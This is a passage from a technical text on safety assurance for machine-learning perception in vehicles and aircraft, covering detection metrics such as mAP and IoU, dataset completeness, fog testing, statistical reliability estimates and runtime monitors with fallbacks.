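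They then count the true positives (TP), which are correct detections, the false positives (FP), which match no real object, and the false negatives (FN), which are missed objects. Precision $P$ is the share of detections that are correct, and recall $R$ is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

$$P=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad R=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

The detector attaches a confidence to each detection. As testers lower the confidence they accept, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision (AP) is the area under the resulting curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over $N$ classes of object:

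$$AP_c=\int_0^1 P_c(R)\,dR,\qquad mAP=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}AP_c.$$

With stop signs as the only class, mAP is the average precision for stop signs. A team that averaged over all 43 classes in the example's data could pass with a useless stop-sign detector. If the other 42 classes scored 0.93 and stop signs scored 0, the mean would still be 0.91.

### Failures that a score of 0.90 can hide

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write that a single value can rarely define a threshold for safe performance, so developers must consider several metrics. Yet their example uses only mAP because, they say, it combines recall, precision and accuracy of position. A model can have an mAP of 0.90 and still fail any one of the three component requirements.

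A detector could find the sign in 90% of frames, never find it in the other 10%, and produce no false positives. Its average precision would be 0.90, but it would miss the sign in twice as many frames as the 95% rule allows.

False detections can leave average precision unchanged, because it depends on how the detections rank by confidence. Suppose the network detects every real stop sign with a confidence above 0.8 but also reports a nonexistent one at 0.5 in every empty frame. Its average precision is 1.00, because every correct detection ranks above every false one. If the car acts on any detection above 0.4, it will respond to a nonexistent stop sign in every empty frame. A cut-off of 0.6 would exclude these false detections, but the mAP requirement doesn't specify a cut-off.

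Precision also depends on the share of test frames that are empty, meaning they show no stop sign. A detector that finds 95% of stop signs and gives a false detection in 1% of empty frames has a precision of 99% if half the test frames show a stop sign. Its precision falls to 32% if 1 frame in 200 shows one, which is closer to ordinary driving.

The position requirement is the hardest to express as an IoU, because position is measured in metres on the road and IoU is a ratio of areas in an image. If the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and the detected box is centred on the sign but too small, the car will overestimate the distance to the sign.

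| True distance | IoU needed to keep the error within 1.2 metres | Error at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 metres | 0.80 | 4 metres |
| 40 metres | 0.94 | 17 metres |
| 80 metres | 0.97 | 33 metres |

Sideways errors affect the IoU differently. If the sign is 0.75 metres wide, a sideways error of only 0.25 metres lowers the IoU to 0.5. Therefore, no single IoU threshold can correspond to 1.2 metres in every direction and at every distance. A map or a lidar could supply the distance instead, but then the IoU would not measure the accuracy of that distance.

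Hawkins requires developers to justify the threshold by showing that an IoU that violates the mAP limit also violates the distance requirement. The safety claim depends on the converse, that every position error above 1.2 metres violates the mAP limit. At 80 metres, a box with an IoU of 0.6 would count as correct under the common 0.5 threshold but still put the sign 23 metres too far away.

Separate limits for missed signs, false detections and position error in metres would avoid these problems. The combined score is useful for comparing candidate networks during development, but Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for safety requirements as an open question.

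### Metrics that weight errors by danger

Several groups have tried to design scores that track safety more closely. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the correlation with a simulated car's collision rate was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for NDS-USC, a score that rewards a box for covering the whole object as seen from the car and for not placing the object farther away than it is. Liao and colleagues designed NDS-USC and the collisions were simulated, so an independent test would be valuable. They also trained a driving model with a loss function that gives more weight to the near side of objects, and report almost 30% fewer collisions.

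Gamerdinger and colleagues multiply how urgently the car needs to perceive an object by the likely severity of a collision with it. Their formula gives the worst case a weight of 16, the next worst 4 and all others 1, so that many easy detections cannot offset one dangerous miss. Their metric builds on an older one from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), where precisions of 0.32, 0.43, 0.50 and 0.52 correspond to safety scores of 0.13, 0.19, 0.47 and 0.58. Both measures give the same ranking, but the gap between the second and third results is much larger in safety score (0.19 to 0.47) than in precision (0.43 to 0.50).

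These scores cover objects that a car might hit or lanes it might leave. A missed stop sign is dangerous because of the junction beyond it. A comparable score for stop signs could give each missed frame more weight the less distance the car has left to stop.

### Why data act as part of the specification

Nobody can write down the whole specification, so labelled images have to convey the rest. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues therefore treat the data requirements as an encoding of the requirements on the model. A wrong label has much the same effect as a wrong sentence in a specification, because the model is trained to reproduce it.

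The example requires each box to contain the whole sign, including any hidden part. If a branch covers half of a sign and a labeller draws a box around the visible half, that box has an IoU of 0.5 with the correct one. A network trained on such labels would draw boxes that are too small, and it would score well on a test set with the same mistake.

Hawkins sorts the data requirements under four criteria.

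| Criterion | Meaning | What the example's developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images resemble what the car will meet, through its own camera | Accepted a different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution, and removed signs not used in the UK |
| Accuracy | The boxes and labels are correct | Trained the labellers and checked random samples |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | Merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and discarded surplus speed-limit signs |
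| Completeness | Each class appears under all the listed conditions | Added synthetic images because heavy rain was too rare |

The criteria can conflict. Including equal numbers of every sign helps the network learn rare ones but misrepresents how often a driver meets each sign. Discarding surplus images of speed-limit signs could also remove the only image of one in heavy rain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), which concerns aircraft, addresses a similar conflict by requiring developers to make the data representative before they check combinations of conditions, because adding data changes the mix and would invalidate an earlier check.

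People outside the development team create the final verification set, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues say that it need not be balanced or complete. It contains extra images of difficult cases, so mAP on this set does not estimate performance on ordinary roads. A team could raise or lower the result by changing the share of difficult images, and the requirement of 0.90 does not specify that share.

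### German images for British roads

The car in the example is for British roads, but its data consist of about 52,000 images from Germany. This may be a minor problem for stop signs, since both countries use a red octagon with the word STOP, but it matters more for other signs. Removing German signs that have no British equivalent satisfies the requirement that the images show only signs found on UK roads. However, the data still lack some British signs, and the balance requirement calls for equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations.

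Roadside signs in Germany and Britain also usually appear on opposite sides of the image, because Germans drive on the right and Britons on the left. Mirroring the images would not fix this, because it would also reverse the lettering.

The camera's position is another concern. Hawkins says in a footnote that the images should reflect where the camera sits on the vehicle, but the example's check mentions only the camera's performance and resolution. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) cautions that perception algorithms trained on passenger-car data may transfer less well to a different viewpoint. The example's network also starts from weights trained for an autonomous truck, whose camera may have been much higher. Hawkins considers the driving scenes similar enough for this to speed up learning without compromising safety. A direct test would be to record a few hundred approaches to British stop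 signs with the car's own camera and compare the network's results on them with its results on German images.

### Counting the combinations

The completeness requirement asks for images of "each viable combination" of the listed features. These are rain (4 levels), fog (4), glare angle (4), ambient light (3), obscuration (3) and damage to the sign (3), which gives

$$4\times4\times4\times3\times3\times3=1{,}728$$

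combinations. With 43 classes of sign there are 74,304, more than the number of images. Shared equally among the classes, the 52,000 images would include about 1,200 stop signs, too few to show even one per combination. Some combinations may not be viable, such as strong glare in thick fog, but real images also cluster in good weather.

One image per combination would be weak evidence that the network detects stop signs reliably. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of stop signs in a given combination, testers need 59 independent images without a miss. Doing this for all 1,728 combinations would take about 102,000 images of stop signs alone. Adding one more feature with four levels, such as distance, would raise that to about 408,000.

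Developers can reduce the number of combinations by grouping levels. Merging low with medium rain, and low with medium fog, leaves 972. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) recommends such grouping for aviation, as long as it does not hide distinctions that matter for safety. It also notes that guidance from the European aviation regulator requires test data to cover the whole ODD but does not specify how to demonstrate completeness.

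Another option is to cover every pair of feature levels instead of every full combination. The table has only 183 such pairs, and one image covers 15 of them. But a set that covers every pair might not contain a difficult case that combines three features, such as Hawkins's example of a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

Checking combinations of listed features also cannot reveal a feature that nobody listed. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a data set that is incomplete because it has too few close-up obstacles. The stop-sign table has no entry for distance, so a data set could cover all 1,728 combinations without including any image of a sign 80 metres away.

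### The test in synthetic haze

Hawkins singles out fog as particularly difficult for the car's sensors and sets the aim that the network should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The test uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, which blends every pixel $x$ of an image with a fog colour $C$:

$$x'=(1-\varepsilon)\,x+\varepsilon C.$$

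At $\varepsilon=0$ the image is unchanged, and at $\varepsilon=1$ it is a single flat colour. Testers raise $\varepsilon$ until the network fails. Hawkins reports that the selected network, "Model 3b", keeps the required mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues call the same plot an "illustrative example", so it is not a measurement of a working stop-sign detector. *DeepCert* also has a model 3B, but that network only distinguishes seven German speed-limit signs, and Paterson, Wu and colleagues measured its accuracy rather than its mAP. Their experiment does show why such a test is useful, because model 3A was more accurate than 3B on clear images (98.8% against 98.4%), but 3B was more accurate once haze exceeded about 0.7.

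*DeepCert* can also prove that no haze level up to a given limit changes the network's answer for a particular image. Paterson, Wu and colleagues did this for two small networks on 30 images, and the proofs gave the same limits as the tests. DeepCert checks which sign the network names, so Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues would use a different method to verify the boxes. They would also repeat the verification on the car's own computer, where the converted network may store its weights less precisely.

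The formula applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the usual physical model, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. For a sign 80 metres away, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the haze level at 80 metres is 0.91, and it falls to 0.5 only when the car is 23 metres from the sign. Stopping from 30 mph in that distance requires braking at 3.9 m/s², which may be too hard for the comfortable stop the example requires.

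Hawkins sets no visibility limit and gives no figure for how well people see stop signs in fog, so the haze result cannot show that the network matches a human driver. If the network falls short, he suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system operates only up to a certain fog level. The car would then need a way to measure the fog.

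## Reliability: estimating how often a model fails

Limits such as 1 missed pedestrian in 6,000 or 1 missed stop sign in 10,000 are useful only if a team can check whether its network meets them. For a relay, engineers can look up a failure rate or test a batch until some fail. A trained model does not wear out, so engineers have to define its reliability in terms of the inputs it receives.

### The failure probability of a classifier

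IEC 61508 rates a safety function that acts only occasionally by its probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. Bensalem and colleagues define the corresponding figure for a classifier $N$. Let $f(x)$ be the correct answer for input $x$, and let $O_p(x)$ be the operational profile, the probability that $x$ is the next input. Then

$$\mathrm{pfd}=\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\{N(x)\neq f(x)\}\;O_p(x).$$

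The term $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 where the model is wrong and 0 where it is right, so the sum is the total probability of the inputs the model gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers call this the generalisation error. Bensalem and colleagues equate it with pfd because both are the chance of a wrong response to a random demand.

For the braking camera, a demand is a pedestrian stepping into the car's path. Suppose the network has these miss rates:

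| Pedestrian | Share of demands | Miss rate | Contribution to pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 98.9% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Against a low sun | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Carrying a large object | 0.1% | 50% | 0.05% |

The network's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is 0.07%, or about 1 in 1,400, and most of this comes from a kind of demand that occurs only once in a thousand. In a town where 5% of demands occur against a low sun, the same network has a pfd of 0.11%. Because the pfd depends on the operational profile (how often each kind of demand occurs) as well as the model, a pfd quoted without its profile is of little use to a buyer.

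The match with IEC 61508 also depends on what counts as an input and as a failure. A camera may record the same pedestrian in a hundred frames, but the car faces only one demand. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) count only the frame in which an object first becomes large enough to recognise, so that they can treat successive inputs as independent. They limit failures to misclassifications that affect safety, such as mistaking a red traffic light for green. Mistaking green for red would only cause a delay, so they exclude it.

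### Estimation, approximation and Bayes error

Bensalem and colleagues split the failure probability into three parts. Let $G$ be the failure probability of the trained network, $G_A$ the lowest that any choice of weights could achieve with the same architecture, and $G^*$ the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Then

$$G=(G-G_A)+(G_A-G^*)+G^*.$$

Suppose $G$ is 1%, $G_A$ is 0.6% and $G^*$ is 0.1%.

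| Part | Size | Cause | Stage at which developers reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error, $G-G_A$ | 0.4% | Training did not find the best weights | Model training |
| Approximation error, $G_A-G^*$ | 0.5% | The architecture cannot represent a better classifier | Model construction, such as choosing the number of layers |
| Bayes error, $G^*$ | 0.1% | The correct answer is uncertain | Project initiation and data collection |

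Better data can reduce the Bayes error even though training cannot. For example, a camera with a wider range of brightness may settle whether a dark shape is a pedestrian. (The formula for pfd assumes a single correct answer for every input, which would make the Bayes error zero. The third part appears only when labels can vary.)

Nobody can measure $G_A$ or $G^*$ directly, because that would mean trying every set of weights and every classifier. A team can estimate only the total error and must infer its parts from experiments. If a larger network trained on the same data makes far fewer errors, approximation error was probably a large part of the total.

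### How long a failure-free test must be

The simplest way to establish a limit on pfd is to test the model until the absence of failures is convincing. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A team that wants 95% confidence chooses $n$ so large that a model at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing:

$$(1-p)^n\le0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

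For $p=10^{-4}$, this gives about 30,000 demands. For a function that works continuously with a constant failure rate $\lambda$ per hour, the same reasoning gives the condition $e^{-\lambda t}\le0.05$, so $t\ge3/\lambda$. At a failure rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, the test takes $3\times10^8$ hours, or about 34,000 years for one vehicle driving day and night. If the vehicle is driven an hour a day, which is closer to how people use cars, it takes about 820,000 vehicle-years.

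An informative annex of IEC 61508 gives figures of this kind for existing software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce them in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, although they object to the method. The 95% figures below use the strict end of each SIL's range as the limit.

| SIL | Limit per demand | Failure-free demands | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
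| 1 | $10^{-2}$ | 300 | $10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{6}$ |
| 2 | $10^{-3}$ | 3,000 | $10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{7}$ |
| 3 | $10^{-4}$ | 30,000 | $10^{-8}$ | $3\times10^{8}$ |
| 4 | $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | $10^{-9}$ | $3\times10^{9}$ |

Showing that the model meets the limit of 1 missed pedestrian in 6,000 requires about 18,000 demands without a miss. If someone steps into the car's path once in 1,000 hours, collecting that many demands takes 18 million hours of driving, or about two years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock. Staged tests and recordings can supply demands much faster, but the team then has to show that these demands resemble those on the road.

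A test plan can also allow for failures, as long as the team sets the number in advance. Allowing one failure raises the required number of demands from 30,000 to about 47,000, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000.

Testing cannot confirm that a system meets the strictest reliability targets. According to Daniels and Tudor, Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged as early as 1993, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, that nobody can confirm such figures for software.

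### What can invalidate the test

The calculation assumes that the demands are independent and follow the operational profile, that the model stays the same, and that someone notices every failure.

Independence fails if the test counts successive frames of the same pedestrian as separate demands. It can also fail over longer periods if the software keeps state between runs. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program with a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it could pass 65,535 times in a row and then fail. A frozen network that handles each image separately has no such counter, but the tracking software that uses its output may. Driving a million cars for an hour each would also miss any failure that only occurs after the first hour, so it is weaker evidence than the total mileage suggests.

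The profile is harder to get right. If nobody on the test route carries a large object, the network in the earlier example will appear to have a pfd of 0.02% instead of 0.07%. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it can run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. A longer test would reveal the fault only if it included that date, and a team that knew which dates mattered would not need the test to find the fault.

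Retraining restarts the count, as it does in field tests, unless the team can justify carrying over the old results. Daniels and Tudor note that a system that fails ten times in 10,000 hours, and is repaired each time, has no known defects but does not justify the confidence that 10,000 failure-free hours would.

If some failures go unnoticed, such as missed pedestrians that the network never logs, the upper limit on the failure probability must be divided by the fraction of failures that observers catch. If they catch only half, 30,000 demands without an observed failure support a limit of $2\times10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-4}$.

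### Hourly targets in ISO 26262

The hourly failure targets in ISO 26262 cover only random hardware failures. Delseny and colleagues point out that, for software, the standard addresses only systematic errors.

Manufacturers can measure how often hardware faults occur. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, 2019) describes the rate at which radiation upsets a chip as an objective measurement. Even for hardware, deciding which upsets count as failures requires judgement.

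A car can meet its hardware target and still miss pedestrians much more often than hardware faults disable its braking function. If those faults occur $10^{-8}$ times per hour, a network that just meets the earlier limit of $1.7\times10^{-7}$ missed pedestrians per hour fails 17 times as often.

Some researchers want to set numerical targets for learned components as well. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) accepts that such components fail systematically, but argues that systematic faults also contribute to the overall failure rate. These faults are likely to remain in a trained model, and engineers can estimate how often they cause failures. They could then use a fault tree to derive the component's target from the target for the whole safety function. The paper considers this practical where a fairly high failure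 probability is acceptable, as with a warning that supplements a human operator.

Stricter targets lead to probabilities that are hard to check. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) takes the permitted rate of dangerous failures for each SIL from a specification for sensor systems and applies it to a model that estimates distances. If the limit is $10^{-6}$ dangerous failures per hour and the model makes 20 estimates a second, only about 1 in 70 billion estimates may be dangerously wrong. For normally distributed errors, as in the paper's example, this corresponds to almost seven standard deviations. No realistic test set can show whether the distribution is still normal that far from the mean, and a model that confuses a lorry with the sky may produce large errors much more often than a normal distribution implies.

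### Dividing the input space into cells

Dong and colleagues try to get more information from a limited test set by examining how the model behaves near each test input. They demonstrate their reliability assessment model on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, where each input is a point in a square and could represent a red or green traffic light. The task is to give an upper bound on the probability that a classifier mislabels the next point.

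They first divide the square into cells small enough that all points in a cell should have the same correct label. To choose the cell size, they measure the smallest distance between points with different labels. This distance is about 0.004 of the square's width, which gives 250 × 250 cells.

Then they estimate the operational profile from $n$ recorded inputs $X_1,\dots,X_n$ by kernel density estimation:

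$$\hat O_p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{j=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_j}{h}\right).$$

The function $K$ places a small hill over each recorded input, and the sum is high where many hills overlap. If the width $h$ is too small, the estimate treats unrecorded inputs as impossible, and if it is too large, the estimate blurs the difference between common and rare inputs. The probability of a cell is the density at its centre multiplied by its area. This step needs no labels, so a manufacturer could use recordings from its fleet.

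For each cell, they draw random points and calculate the share $\lambda_i$ that the classifier gets wrong. The correct label comes from a recorded point in the cell, if there is one. In an empty cell, the label the classifier gives most often counts as correct. If a cell contains recorded points with different labels, they set $\lambda_i$ to 1 as a precaution.

Finally, they weight each cell's error rate by the probability $O_{p,i}$ of meeting that cell and add up the results:

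$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}O_{p,i}\,\lambda_i.$$

They also combine the sampling uncertainties of all the cells into an upper bound on $\lambda$. The results for the Siemens data and two other artificial data sets were as follows.

| Data set | Test error | Average error with equal weights | Estimated failure probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 1.80% | 0.298% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
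| Sparse | 8.00% | 0.803% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense | 0.79% | 0.474% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In the Siemens data, weighting by the profile raises the estimate because many inputs lie near the boundary between red and green, where the classifier makes most of its errors.

The upper bounds look far too tight because they cover sampling error but not the possibility that an assumption is wrong. The paper reports a variance of 0.000004 for the Siemens estimate, but this fits its upper bound only if the number is the standard deviation. If it were the variance, the bound would be about 0.88%.

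The gap between the estimates and the test errors is a bigger concern. If the test points follow the operational profile, the test error is also an estimate of the failure probability, yet for the sparse data it is almost ten times the model's estimate. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the robustness of these classifiers. Another possible cause is the vote in empty cells. If a classifier is wrong everywhere in a cell, its vote is wrong too, and the method records no errors there. For example, if a network misses everyone carrying plywood, the method would record no errors in that region unless somebody had labelled an example.

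Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote depends on a strong assumption and that it fails in regions where a model performs worse than random guessing. They suggest detecting these regions or paying people to label them.

### From points in a square to images

Images have too many dimensions for this division. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, and splitting the range of each number in two would give $2^{196608}$ cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and can redraw it from them. They estimate the profile in the compressed space, redraw a random sample of the recorded images, test small changes to the pixels of each one, and take a weighted average of the results.

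Errors within one neighbourhood can be so rare that plain sampling may find none. Adaptive multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It selects the 10% of samples closest to causing an error, draws new samples near them, and repeats. Six rounds of 1,000 samples reach a probability of one in a million with 6,000 samples instead of several million.

The tests used handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). For each data set, the researchers trained one network normally and another by adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

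| Network | Test error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the estimated failure probability by more than two thirds. The two measures moved in opposite directions because the estimate assumes that inputs are spread evenly over all small pixel changes around each image. A real camera does not produce such changes evenly, so 31.5% is not a forecast for ordinary new photographs. Dong and colleagues note that the changes should ideally follow natural variations such as lighting. The computing time is manageable, at 6.74 seconds per photograph, or about two days for the 25,000 they sampled.

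### Case studies with robots and patients

The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes, tanks and other objects. Dong and colleagues traced how misclassifying an object could bring the vehicle too close to it, and built a fault tree to connect the network's failure probability to that hazard. They proposed the performance of human divers and remote operators as a benchmark, but found too little historical data on it to give the tree a numerical target. Adversarial training lowered the network's estimated failure probability, but its mean average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

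Results were less favourable for a physical ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training reduced the mean average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and for one-way signs from 0.99 to 0.52. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of precision can harm reliability even if the network becomes more robust.

A third case was CORONET, a decision tree that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. The method gave much the same result as 100,000 plain random samples, which is a useful check on the calculation. But CORONET has only eleven inputs, so this agreement doesn't show that the method is accurate for compressed images.

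Dong and colleagues acknowledge substantial limits to their method. Training data balanced between classes do not represent the operational profile, so developers would have to reweight them or collect new data. If the profile changes in use, the estimate has to change too. They call the assumption that errors in different cells are independent "hard to justify in practice". They cover only classification and leave tracking, object location and detection timing to future work. They doubt that an equally rigorous method with weaker assumptions exists.

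### Bounds from an ordinary test set

A team can avoid using cells by measuring the error on a test set and adding a margin for what the test may have missed. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes using the result as the failure probability in a safety analysis. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an example with a camera that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis.

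The network examines 12 images of a sign, and the software confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. The safety assessment allows the component to miss a sign in $2\times10^{-4}$ of taxi operations. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, then

$$P(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This equals $2\times10^{-4}$ at $p\approx0.124$. Pai sets the requirement a little lower, at 0.1, which would give about $5\times10^{-5}$.

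To decide how many test images this requires, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality. The measured error differs from the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with a probability of at most $\delta$ if the number of independent samples is

$$n\ge\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.012$, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and $\delta=0.001$, the test needs 26,393 images.

The number is this low because the voting rule lets the network fail on one image in ten. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples for rare errors, since $n$ grows with the square of $1/\varepsilon$. Using it to show with 95% confidence that a network without observed errors has an error rate below $10^{-4}$ requires 184 million samples, compared with 30,000 in the failure-free calculation.

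The voting rule helps only if errors are independent between images, which is doubtful for the same reasons as with stop signs. If 1 sign in 1,000 goes unrecognised in every image, perhaps because it is bent or dirty, the component misses five times as many signs as the assessment allows. The error rate per image rises by only about 0.1 percentage points, so a test with a tolerance of 1.2 points would not reveal the problem.

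### The two-step method of Bensalem and colleagues

Bensalem and colleagues aim for a guarantee about the whole system. They want to show that

$$P(\mathrm{err}\le\varepsilon)>1-\delta,$$

meaning that the error probability is at most $\varepsilon$, with a confidence above $1-\delta$. Existing methods do not achieve this for large networks, in their view. Formal proofs become too expensive as networks grow, and testing can find faults but cannot show that none remain.

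Engineers first analyse and test the complete system to find which component errors matter and how they interact with other parts. They write the system's requirements as logical formulas about its behaviour over time, such as "if a pedestrian is in the path, the car brakes within half a second". The formulas must allow for perception errors. If perception errors are unrelated to failures elsewhere, one error rate for the whole network is enough. Otherwise, the engineers need an error probability for each input.

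Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. But if all the misses occur in fog, which is present 1% of the time, each sensor misses 10% of pedestrians in fog. If the misses are independent within fog, both sensors miss the same pedestrian in 1% of foggy cases, or once in 10,000 cases overall, which is 100 times as often.

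The second step concerns the component alone. Bensalem and colleagues do not expect the network to provide the guarantee without help, so they pair it with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups the network's past decisions by similarity and draws a box around each group, positive for correct decisions and negative for wrong ones. It accepts new decisions that fall in a positive box and rejects those in a negative box. One statistical bound limits the error within each box. A second limits how often future inputs fall outside the boxes, where the monitor cannot classify them with confidence.

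Bensalem and colleagues leave the step from these two bounds to the overall guarantee as future work. A simple combination of the bounds would require an enormous amount of data. Suppose there are 1,000 boxes and the team wants 95% confidence that all of them have an error rate below $10^{-4}$. If it divides the permitted 5% chance of being wrong equally among the boxes, each box needs about 99,000 failure-free samples, or 99 million in total. A better derivation might need fewer samples, but none exists yet.

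The proposal also needs a formal method for deriving system-level guarantees from component-level ones, which Bensalem and colleagues list as a requirement but do not provide. The final guarantee is specific to the operational distribution, so it no longer applies when that distribution changes.

### Whether a deterministic model can have a failure rate

All these methods assign a probability to something that always gives the same answer to the same input. Daniels and Tudor reject this for software in general, because programs do not corrode or fatigue and a program is either right or wrong for a given input. The usual statistics treat each run as a Bernoulli trial, with a fixed chance of success. They argue that this chance is rarely fixed, because it depends on the program's memory and surroundings, and they intend their counter and leap-year examples to show this.

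Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the examples do not satisfy the conditions for a Bernoulli process. A counter that always overflows on the same run does not meet those conditions, so it cannot refute the statistics where they are met. In a mailing-list message, *Safety-Critical Systems eJournal* (2022), Ladkin does call the warning against misusing statistics apt, though he faults the concept of probability behind it. Littlewood and Strigini also published *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*.

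Pai gives the clearest explanation of why a trained model can have a failure rate. The model is deterministic, but its inputs arrive at random, so its errors have a long-run frequency. He therefore includes the model's insufficient performance in the fault tree alongside hardware failures, and acknowledges that this departs from normal practice.

Failure statistics suit a frozen network that processes single images better than they suit most programs. The network has no memory, so the objection about counters does not apply. Its errors are also common enough to count, whereas a good conventional program may show none during the whole test. The objection about surroundings still holds, because a road or season missing from the test can change the failure probability even if the network stays the same.

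*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls measuring the safety of software through random failures "technically infeasible". That is a fair description for a rate of $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, but a well-designed test can verify a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Standards bodies are also working on statistical methods, such as those for assessing the robustness of neural networks in BSI's draft *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3 Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026).

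The 2026 paper's other objection, that failure rates do not help engineers find the design problems behind systematic failures, is harder to answer. Two networks can both miss 1 pedestrian in 1,400, one because of scattered errors in poor light and the other because it overlooks almost everyone carrying something large. The second network's developers could remove most of its misses with the right training images, but they could not tell from the failure rate which images to collect.

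## Availability and maintainability: monitoring, fallback and retraining

A network that meets its failure limit will still make some errors on the road. Engineers can add a runtime monitor to catch these errors as they happen and retrain the network so that later versions make fewer. Monitoring affects the function's availability, and retraining is its main form of maintenance.

### What "down" means when nothing is broken

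The classical formula for availability uses two averages, mean up time (MUT) and mean down time (MDT):

$$A=\frac{\mathrm{MUT}}{\mathrm{MUT}+\mathrm{MDT}}.$$

If a relay works for 10,000 hours on average before it fails and is then down for 8 hours until someone replaces it, its availability is 99.92%.

The braking function is also down whenever its monitor has switched it off. This down time lasts until conditions change, for example because the sun moves or the car turns a corner, and a repair does not end it.

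The time the function loses depends on how rejections are spread out and how long each one lasts. Suppose the monitor rejects 2.88% of frames from a camera running at 20 frames a second.

| Pattern of rejections | Mean up time | Mean down time | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered single frames, which the software skips | 1.7 s | 0.05 s | 97% |
| Runs of 100 frames | 169 s | 5 s | 97% |
| Scattered single frames, each of which switches the function off for 5 seconds | 1.7 s | 5 s | 25% |

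Tracking software can bridge a single missing frame, so the first pattern does little harm. A function with the third pattern would be useless, even though its monitor makes the same decisions about individual frames.

### How a runtime monitor works

A monitor calculates a score $s(x)$ for each input $x$, and a high score means the model's output is suspect. If the score is above a threshold $\tau$, the system ignores the output and starts a fallback.

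*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) distinguishes three types of monitor. An ODD monitor checks the operating conditions, such as whether the car is on a city street. An out-of-distribution monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that this particular model is making an error, using the model's internal values, confidence, uncertainty or output consistency. Much of the literature uses "out-of-distribution detection" for both of the last two types.

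Confidence is the score that takes the least computation, but it may be unavailable when the braking camera most needs monitoring. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a missed object may leave no candidate detection, and therefore no confidence value to check. Estimating uncertainty can take a lot of computation. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that runs the network 128 times for each prediction, or 2,560 times a second at 20 frames a second.

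The fallback can take several forms. Salay and Czarnecki list static recovery and graceful degradation among ISO 26262's methods for handling software errors. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, give three options for a vehicle: make a controlled stop, switch to a second model or a simple conventional controller, or slow down and alert the driver. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019) adds running the model again. A frozen network would give the same output for the same image, so the rerun would need the next frame.

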